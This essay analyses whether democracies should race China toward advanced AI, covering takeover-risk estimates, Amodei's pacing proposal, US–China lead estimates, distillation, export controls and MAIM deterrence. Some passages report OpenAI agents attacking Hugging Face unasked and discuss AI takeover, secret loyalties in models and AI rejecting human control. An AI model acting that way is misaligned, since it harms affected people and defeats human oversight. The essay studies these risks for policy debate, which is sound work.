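Someone who fully accepts one of these doctrines hardly needs to compare probabilities, but many experts hedge. Amadori and colleagues treat Leopold Aschenbrenner as a clear example of the dominance doctrine, yet they also quote his warning that, unless researchers solve alignment, superintelligent systems might conspire to cut humans out. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25 per cent, a figure that includes misuse and conflict as well as AI failures. For people like them, the comparison depends on how likely they think each outcome is.

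Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much the risk of an AI takeover depends on preparation. He puts the risk at 7 per cent under his most favourable plan, in which strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent under his least favourable, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. The plans in between require less political will than the most favourable one and leave less time for safety work.

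The difference between the two extremes is 68 percentage points. On these estimates, racing would raise the risk of takeover by 10 points, as in the invented example, if it moved the world only about a seventh of the way from the best plan to the worst. A 10-point rise therefore looks plausible, but the figures are one researcher's judgement. They also don't measure what one country could achieve by holding back alone, because the 7 per cent depends on other countries cooperating.

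### Who might seize power

How bad a tyranny would be may depend on who the tyrant is. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power by how much they worry him. He considers who has the most access to AI, who already has political power and who has a history of repression.

The CCP comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own citizens, but a government might get around these safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. Non-democratic countries with large data centres come third. They do not develop advanced models themselves, but they could seize the data centres and run such models there. AI companies come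 last. They have the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash through their products, but they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to put AI companies on the list. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power the industry was concentrating, and that this concentration had happened almost by accident.

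Amodei may underestimate the risk from companies by ranking them last. He does so because a company would have to build the tools of an autocracy itself, which would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But if a company's leaders had built a secret loyalty into its models, the government might buy and install those tools itself. Whether companies belong below states therefore depends partly on how well governments can inspect the AI they use.

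The ranking also combines how likely an actor is to seize power with how bad its rule would be. Amodei puts China first both because it is the country most likely to overtake the United States and because its government is already repressive. Anyone using his list to decide whether to race has to separate the two factors, because racing could greatly reduce the chance of Chinese domination without affecting how bad it would be. Racing could also make a seizure of power by an American official or company more likely.

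Amodei writes that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead, and that the tools democracies need to resist autocracies could create tyranny at home. He still thinks democracies have to stay ahead, largely because he expects authoritarian countries to keep building AI if democracies stop. So he sees a high chance of rival domination if democracies don't try to stay ahead. If an enforceable agreement were possible, that chance would be lower and his case for a lead would be weaker.

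### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Davidson (2025), in the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that AI control would be better than control by a human dictator. Most people assume the opposite. Evolution and daily life often reward people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful, honest and kind. Developers can also monitor a system in training more closely than any society can monitor a person. Davidson thinks today's models already live up to human moral standards better than people do.

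The comparison is between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power, and both are probably worse than average. If an AI took over, its developers would have failed to make it accept human control, so they might also have failed to give it good values. A person who seized control of the world would be more likely than most people to be narcissistic or ruthless.

This selection can reverse the result. Suppose 90 of 100 possible AI systems have good values, compared with 60 of 100 possible human leaders. A good AI has a 1 per cent chance of seizing power and a bad one has a 50 per cent chance. A good leader has a 5 per cent chance and a bad one has a 10 per cent chance. About 15 per cent of AI takeovers would put a system with good values in charge, while about 43 per cent of human takeovers would put a good leader in charge, even though more of the AI systems had good values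 to begin with. These numbers are invented too, and others would give the opposite answer.

Davidson replies that an AI might reject human control and still have adopted much of what its developers taught it about right and wrong, so a takeover would be weaker evidence of bad values. Davidson also argues that people are more likely to act out of sadism or revenge, whereas an AI with strange goals would not aim to make anyone suffer. However, a completely secure ruler would have less reason to mistreat people than one who feared a revolt.

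The weakest part of Davidson's argument is the step from today's models to future ones. He acknowledges that developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success rather than kindness. An AI trained this way might use the future for something that people would find almost worthless. A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* says that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. The commenter also notes that "might be worse" is a weaker claim than "will be worse in expectation", the way many readers seemed to take the title.

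If Davidson is right, tyranny should be scored as worse than loss of control. That strengthens the case for racing if racing reduces the total chance of a human takeover, as it does in the original example (from 35 to 25 per cent). If racing merely replaces foreign tyrants with domestic ones, his argument doesn't support it. Nor does his argument settle whether an American who seized power would be better than a Chinese leader who did. Ordinary Americans' commitment to democracy is poor evidence of how such a person would rule, because an American who seized power would have just overthrown democracy.

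### Extinction or lasting tyranny

How extinction compares with tyranny depends a great deal on how long the tyranny lasts. Suppose humanity could otherwise expect 10,000 good years, and life under a tyrant is half as good. A century of tyranny would then be equivalent to losing 50 good years, permanent tyranny to losing 5,000, and immediate extinction to losing all 10,000.

In the original example, neither kind of tyranny would justify racing if loss of control meant extinction, because tyranny would have to score more than 100, meaning that life under the tyrant was worse than no life at all. But if racing raised the chance of losing control to only 12 per cent, the threshold would fall to 20. Racing would then be worthwhile to avoid permanent tyranny but not tyranny that lasted a century.

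This calculation gives full weight to people who have not yet been born. Someone who cares only about people alive today would reach a different result. If those people have 40 years left on average, a tyranny that lasts a century would spoil the rest of their lives, so its score is 50 whether or not it eventually ends.

Loss of control also does not have to mean extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state gradually, without a sudden takeover. Voting and consumer choice might do less to keep these systems serving people as AI replaces human work and thinking. If people lived comfortably in such a world, it would be much less bad than extinction, and a smaller fear of a rival would be enough to justify racing. If they gradually lost what they needed to live, the outcome could be nearly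 as bad as extinction.

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei fears that AI-based tyranny would last because machines would carry out orders that people might refuse. He also thinks tyranny could last without one country dominating the world, if several powers each had AI strong enough to deter the others and repress their own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Such a balance would prevent conquest but do little for citizens who had no powerful AI of their own.

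No past ruler could manage without human helpers, so there is no direct evidence of how long such a regime would last. The people at the top might quarrel, or a successor might loosen the system. Domination through trade and technical standards would be easier to undo, because other countries could build alternatives over time. Someone who expects a rival to dominate only in this slower way should rate its victory as much less bad than someone who expects it to command an army of machines.

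### Would a democratic pioneer stay democratic?

A democracy might stop being one after winning the AI race, so its victory might not be the good outcome that the moral case for racing assumes. Amodei writes that democracies are needed to fight autocracies but can turn on their own people, as an immune system can attack the body it protects. He notes that some safeguards for citizens are already eroding in some democracies.

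A government might gain too much power without breaking any law. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record conversations in public places on a massive scale without violating the Constitution. In the past it would have struggled to make sense of so many recordings, but with AI it could transcribe them all and work out how loyal each citizen was. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

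Concentrated wealth could weaken democracy too. Amodei argues that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people's work, and that people would lose this leverage if AI did the work instead. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. In January 2026 Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion, and Amodei can imagine AI creating personal fortunes well into the trillions. Owners that rich might effectively control policy while elections continued.

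The chance of a seizure of power is therefore too narrow a measure of what racing could do to a democracy. Someone could think a seizure very unlikely and still expect a democracy that wins the race to become much less democratic. Slow erosion would probably be less bad than a coup, because people could still organise and vote, but it might be considerably more likely.

### How the choice looks from outside the race

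Most of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China, and they may judge the outcomes differently from people in those countries. An American may see American domination as harmless, or even as a success. Someone in Brazil or Nigeria might be almost as reluctant to live under American control as under Chinese control. If racing shifted 15 percentage points of probability from Chinese to American domination, a person who dreaded both equally would gain nothing but would still face the extra risk of humans losing control of AI.

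A country that feels directly threatened has more reason to take sides. Amodei considers it especially important to help democracies under attack, and names Ukraine and Taiwan. People in Taiwan might accept much more risk from AI to reduce the chance of Chinese rule. They would rate Chinese domination as very bad mainly because China claims their territory, regardless of what its government does elsewhere.

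An EA Forum post, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues against Amodei that a government's authoritarian treatment of its own people does not by itself make it a threat to anyone else. Outsiders, it argues, should ask whether a country is aggressive abroad. The post points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the CCP's use of AI for repression.

This is a fair criticism of using autocracy at home as a measure of danger abroad. But a country's past behaviour abroad is not a reliable guide either, because it was shaped by rivals who could resist. A government that had been cautious for decades might behave differently once nobody could stop it. That applies to the United States as well as to China, so an outsider has reason to worry about either country gaining a decisive lead.

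## How much of a lead can be spent on caution

Someone who fears both a rival's victory and haste at home can try to get well ahead and then use part of the lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner suggested this in 2024, imagining a country with a two-year lead that could pause for six months without losing it. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei turned the idea into a proposal for the whole industry. Whether it can work depends on how many months ahead the United States is and how many of those months a slowdown would use.

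### Amodei's rule

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

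He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time, as they can from today's. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believes the risk would fall greatly. Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make each one safe.

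His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as regulators sometimes work inside banks. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

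For the second step, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of authoritarian rivals. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes the passage in full. Amodei's concern is that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore also wants to make the lead as large as possible. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his measures, which include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to smuggling and remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft. He believes they could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

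The extra year or two may be longer than the lead that is supposed to allow it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's own estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If China kept its pace, the United States could use a six-month lead to delay for six months, and the two countries would then be level. To delay longer without falling behind, the United States would have to widen its lead, or China would have to slow down too.

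### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. As Parekh explains, pacing would stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

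Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety researchers can use the model during the wait. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, and has paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more.

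A fourteen-day wait is short. If a company finished such a model every four months, the wait would take up about 12 per cent of the time between models, compared with 50 to 75 per cent for the period Amodei recommends. The company could also keep using the previous model, so research would slow by less than these percentages. The six-week training delay is longer, at about a quarter of a six-month lead. But Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them, and OpenAI's old promise to step aside is a reason not to rely on them.

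OpenAI has promised less. Altman said he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, and committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says that neither has given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, OpenAI has also had unplanned delays of weeks to months from failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. He argues that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks with little loss of speed overall.

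### How far ahead the United States is

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It puts China six to seven months behind. Its main source is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average.

Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the analysis suggests adding about two months to the lead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites a smaller estimate from Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models (those anyone can download), but reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

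The lead also varies by task. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little help. According to data Kumari cites from Larridin, a company that measures AI use, some Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks. Since AI research is largely software work, the lead may be smallest in one of the skills that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

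Spending a lead on caution requires a fairly accurate estimate of how long it is, because an error of two months is a third of a six-month lead. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and slows down by a third for a year. In that year it makes as much progress as it would normally make in eight months. If China keeps its pace, it gains four months, and the American lead falls to two.

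China might slow down too, because it learns from American models. Suppose half of its pace depends on American progress. When the United States slows by a third, China then slows by a sixth and makes ten months of progress, so the lead shrinks by only two months. In general:

**lead lost = length of the slowdown × share by which the leader slows × (1 − the rival's dependence)**

The effect on China would probably be delayed, since a follower learns from models the leader built some time ago. If the delay were six months, China would make six months of progress in the first half of the year and five in the second, and the United States would lose three months of its lead.

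| How much China's pace depends on American progress | Lead lost in a year | Lead left | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not at all** | 4 months | 2 months | 18 months |
| **Half, after a six-month delay** | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| **Half, at once** | 2 months | 4 months | 36 months |
| **Completely, at once** | None | 6 months | Never |

By the same formula, a country with a six-month lead could delay its own progress by a year only if at least half of its rival's pace depended on following it. A two-year delay would require at least three-quarters.

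The example assumes that both countries would otherwise advance at the same steady pace, that China does not respond by working harder, and that the United States can return to full speed at any time. An intelligence explosion would break the first assumption. China could make up several months of ordinary progress very quickly if it entered one while the United States was still holding back.

### How much China gains by following

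ChinaTalk calls this kind of progress "drafting", after the cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. It includes distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, but Chinese laboratories can also use methods that American ones have already proved, steal secrets, or wait until specialised training data gets cheaper. If one of two identical laboratories waits a few months and buys the same data for a tenth of the price, it gets the same results and has money left for other things.

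The author thinks the best estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which would leave a gap close to the one Epoch measured. The author thinks drafting as a whole shortens it by slightly more than that, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

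IFP had little evidence, mainly distillation experiments by DeepSeek. Chinese companies also dispute how much they copy. Moonshot, for example, denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

IFP's estimate also doesn't measure how much China's speed depends on American progress, which is the figure used in the worked example. Distillation may close half of the gap that computing power would otherwise create, but China wouldn't necessarily lose half of its speed if American progress stopped. It could spend months learning from models that American companies had already released.

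### Limiting computing power or AI-run research

One way to slow down is to limit the computing power that companies use to develop models. This would shorten a lead less than it might seem, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If 16 times as much computing power, or four doublings, adds 13 months to a lead, and each doubling adds the same amount, then American laboratories that gave up half of their computing power would lose only about 3.25 months of their lead in the long run.

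How much lead they kept would depend on the drafting, which might still give China 6.5 months or might instead give it half of whatever lead remained.

| Computing power given up | American advantage left | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if it recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| **Half** | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | About 5 months |
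| **Three-quarters** | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. These figures are consistent with that conclusion for a cut of half, but a cut of three-quarters could eliminate the lead.

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion from different figures. By his figures, the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the laboratory's advantage might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. On that basis, the American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

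The American advantage in computing power would also matter outside research. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, Parrack calculates that the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces. He defines pacing as slowing research without slowing deployment. If Ding is right that widespread use decides which country rises, the United States would lose fairly little by giving up a few months at the frontier.

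Both calculations depend on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. The wide gap between 16 to 1 for the top laboratories and 3.5 to 1 for a single pair also makes it very uncertain how much American companies could safely give up. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than the research behind it, so a theft could wipe out the lead however many chips the United States had. Parrack says leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, and counts time to improve security as one of the benefits of pacing.

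A limit on using AI to do AI research could use up more of a lead. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the same were true of the whole American industry, a complete ban on such help would cut its pace by nearly half. After a year, it would have lost almost six months of lead to a rival that kept using AI and did not depend on American progress. A waiting period uses up much less of the lead because researchers can still use the older models.

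### Holding back finished models

Companies could also keep developing AI at full speed but wait longer to release each model. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities still grow just as fast inside the companies. But American regulation seems to be moving toward such delays, and they would reduce the lead over China little, if at all. If learning from American models saves China about six months, and American companies hold their models back for six months more, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap would probably stay the same, and might widen.

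This is good news for someone who fears China, but less so for someone who fears the first AGI developer. During the delay, a few people inside each company would have exclusive access to the unreleased models, which Davidson and his co-authors describe as a route to a coup. The companies could also use those models to build the next ones. A delay therefore reduces the danger from the first developer only if outsiders can inspect the models before release and the company limits what its own staff do with them.

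### Controls that are already slowing China

American companies are trying to stop distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning in under 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent. These safeguards protect coding less well, because a developer using a model to write software can still see each action it takes and test whether the code works.

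A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of capacity. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI computing power from data centres abroad, and about a third of the computing power that could train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk thinks the rule could add six months to America's lead in computing power if the department enforces it.

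Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation safeguards will affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on rented computing power will mostly hold back the large training runs for new ones. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 had already missed its expected November release date and could slip into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

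These measures widen the lead, but they may also make each month of slowing down use up more of it. If China can no longer learn from American models, it will not slow down when they stop improving. The formula above allows a delay of 14 months with a seven-month lead over a rival that gets half of its pace by following, and 13.5 months with a 13.5-month lead over a rival that doesn't follow at all. The larger lead is safer because it doesn't depend on China continuing to copy, but it may not allow a much longer delay.

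### How Washington and Beijing responded

Trump rejected the proposal. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the first essay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Yet the Treasury and the National Security Council were behind the rule on rented computing power. The administration has therefore adopted part of Amodei's plan to widen the lead, but not his plan to use it to slow down.

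Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the response to the essay in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and to exclude China from global AI governance. Alberto also says that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", but this needs confirmation, since such a direct reply from a head of state would be unusual.

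Neither response rules out narrower cooperation, and the two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But under Amodei's plan, China would have to accept a widening American lead while it waits to see whether the United States will use that lead for caution. So far, the American government has given China little reason to expect that it will.

### Would any lead be large enough?

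Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Several told her that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but the implicit target for the lead seemed to be "the larger, the better". If so, the United States may never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

She thinks the reason is psychological. Whenever tests show that China is behind, people point to another advantage, such as its talent, electricity, data or success in spreading AI through the economy. She argues that most of these would make little difference to the most advanced models during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the chips it lacks. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019,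 87 still did in 2025.

Parrack and ChinaTalk both argue that the United States already has a large enough lead to slow down, and thezvi considers that lead even larger than Amodei does. Qian's objection applies better to officials, who are more likely to be blamed for losing a lead than for failing to use it. A government could partly answer her objection by deciding in advance how large a lead it needs, whose measure it will use, and how much it will slow down once it has that lead. Amodei's rule sets a maximum for the slowdown but no lead at which it must begin.

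### Does a wider lead make the rival more dangerous?

The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. It cites a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader can end up pausing while the follower sprints. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but a chip shortage does not make it stop. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

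The formula from Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, helps to weigh this objection. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If export controls raised the lead to 0.3 but also raised China's enmity to 0.6, its safety would still be 0.5. Widening a lead therefore increases safety only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the rival's enmity.

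Language could also affect that fear. In a reader's letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that export controls may be sound but doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". He would instead stress the danger that both countries share.

Amodei would probably answer that an American slowdown without controls would hand the lead to a government he considers more dangerous. This is a good reply if China would push ahead whatever the United States did, but it is weaker if China's effort is partly a response to American policy.

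### Who would set the pace?

Someone who fears the first AGI developer may also object that pacing leaves today's leaders in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

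The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new competitors. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture an obvious reason not to upset Anthropic.

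The second essay answers some of this. The proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would avoid its costs. According to Parekh, government testers or licensed outsiders could block internal training as well as releases. That would let people outside the company stop a dangerous model before it was finished. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But thezvi doubts that risk reports and audits will constrain companies much, since a company could satisfy the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose.

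Even a well-enforced law would leave a few American companies with the best AI in the world, under a government that could take them over. Pacing would give legislatures and courts more time to restrain both the companies and the government, but under Amodei's limit, that time depends on the lead over China. If the lead shrank, the companies would have to speed up again, even if the safeguards at home were not ready.

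## Arrangements meant to keep anyone from a decisive lead

A country can slow down alone only while it keeps its lead. Other proposals try to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead, by threatening sabotage, merging AI projects or agreeing not to build superintelligence. The test for each is whether it reduces both the danger that a rival will dominate and the danger from the first AGI developer, or reduces one by increasing the other.

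### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project to keep the rival from turning a lead into permanent supremacy. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

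Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any state that tries to build superintelligence alone, whatever its intentions. Such a state could dominate the others if it kept control of the system and would endanger them if it lost control, so MAIM addresses both fears in relations between states.

Suppose China learns that an American laboratory has handed its AI research over to thousands of AI systems working without human help. Hendrycks calls this an "intelligence recursion" and gives it as an example of a line that no state should cross. China might first disrupt a training run covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, then strike data centres or power stations. As a last resort, it might attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. If the United States expected these responses, it might not start the recursion.

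In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think sabotage is feasible today because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They expect MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

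MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for this kind of deterrence to work. They fall into three groups:

| What states must do | Conditions |
|---|---|
| **See** | A state cannot get superintelligence without crossing a certain line; its rivals can tell when it does; everyone knows where the line is |
| **Threaten** | The rivals are able to stop the project, and willing to accept the costs of doing so |
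| **Believe** | The state expects to lose more than it could gain, and lets that affect its decision |

### Could a rival see that someone had crossed the line?

AI takes over research gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, for example. Since no particular percentage of automated work would clearly justify an attack, a state could keep advancing in steps too small to provoke one. A ban on models that help with AI research would also be hard to separate from a ban on better coding models. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge all this, and even developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do.

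Another objection is that the intelligence explosion might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years. They add that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly what would provoke it. States could clarify their limits in regular talks, and a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

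Their comparison overlooks that everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas automated AI research looks much like any other work in a data centre. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat is convincing only if the state making it can already see what its rival is doing.

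### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

A laboratory that saves copies of a model during training can restart from the last good one if an attack corrupts the model. Attacks on hardware may also do limited damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Parrack's estimate, destroying 11 per cent of a laboratory's chips would slow its research by about 6 per cent.

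In war games a MIRI essayist has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to delay progress rather than stop it permanently. A delay on both sides would still give researchers more time for safety work, without requiring whichever country is ahead to give up its lead.

A delay may not be enough to deter anyone, however. Suppose a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 100, values holding back at 0, and would lose 10 if its project failed. It should go ahead if it has more than about a 9 per cent chance of success, so to deter it, its rivals would need about a 91 per cent chance of stopping it. If failure also brought a war that raised the loss to 100, they would need only a 50 per cent chance. Threatening a wider war therefore makes deterrence easier but makes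 a failure of deterrence much worse.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives way or suffers an attack. In the example, the loss from failure would then be close to zero, so even a tiny chance of success would be worth taking. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. A state that insisted on building superintelligence would have to spend resources protecting its project, and might choose less risky methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, others would at least know its intentions.

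### The danger of escalation

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence, unlike MAIM, had a clear line and an almost certain response to crossing it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these differences matter less than they seem, because MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds. The victim doesn't have to know who disrupted the project. But if the victim blamed the wrong country, or retaliated against everyone it suspected, the crisis could spread.

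Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence itself. Without agreed limits, a country such as Russia, with little advanced AI of its own, might prefer a preventive war to waiting. Agreed steps of escalation would give both sides chances to back down. This is a good answer if states would attack anyway. But if most governments would otherwise do nothing, as Rendall and colleagues think they might, a doctrine that encourages sabotage could create some of the danger it is supposed to control.

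Security measures make the problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. For that reason, Hendrycks and Khoja do not want countries to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. But governments have good reasons to keep out thieves, and many of the measures that do this would also keep out a rival's spies.

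MAIM would do little to protect citizens who fear their own government. A president could fill the army with obedient AI systems without building superintelligence, and foreign governments might decide that stopping this was not worth a war. MAIM does reduce the danger from a lone superintelligence project abroad, but it also raises the risk of conflict.

### One Western project or several?

A government could instead end the race among its own companies by merging them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single project, probably under heavy US government influence, with several competing ones.

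A merger would remove the main reason for Western developers to hurry, the risk that another Western developer might overtake them. It would also leave fewer developers who could make a fatal mistake. If each of five projects had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, there would be about a 23 per cent chance that at least one did. In practice the risks would not be independent, and a single project might be more reckless than the average of the five.

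The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool its chips, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow it down. If it pulled further ahead of China, it would have more time for caution, unless China sped up in response. A single project would probably be easier to protect from spies because there would be fewer places to guard, but the government might be able to protect a handful of projects well enough, which would weaken this argument.

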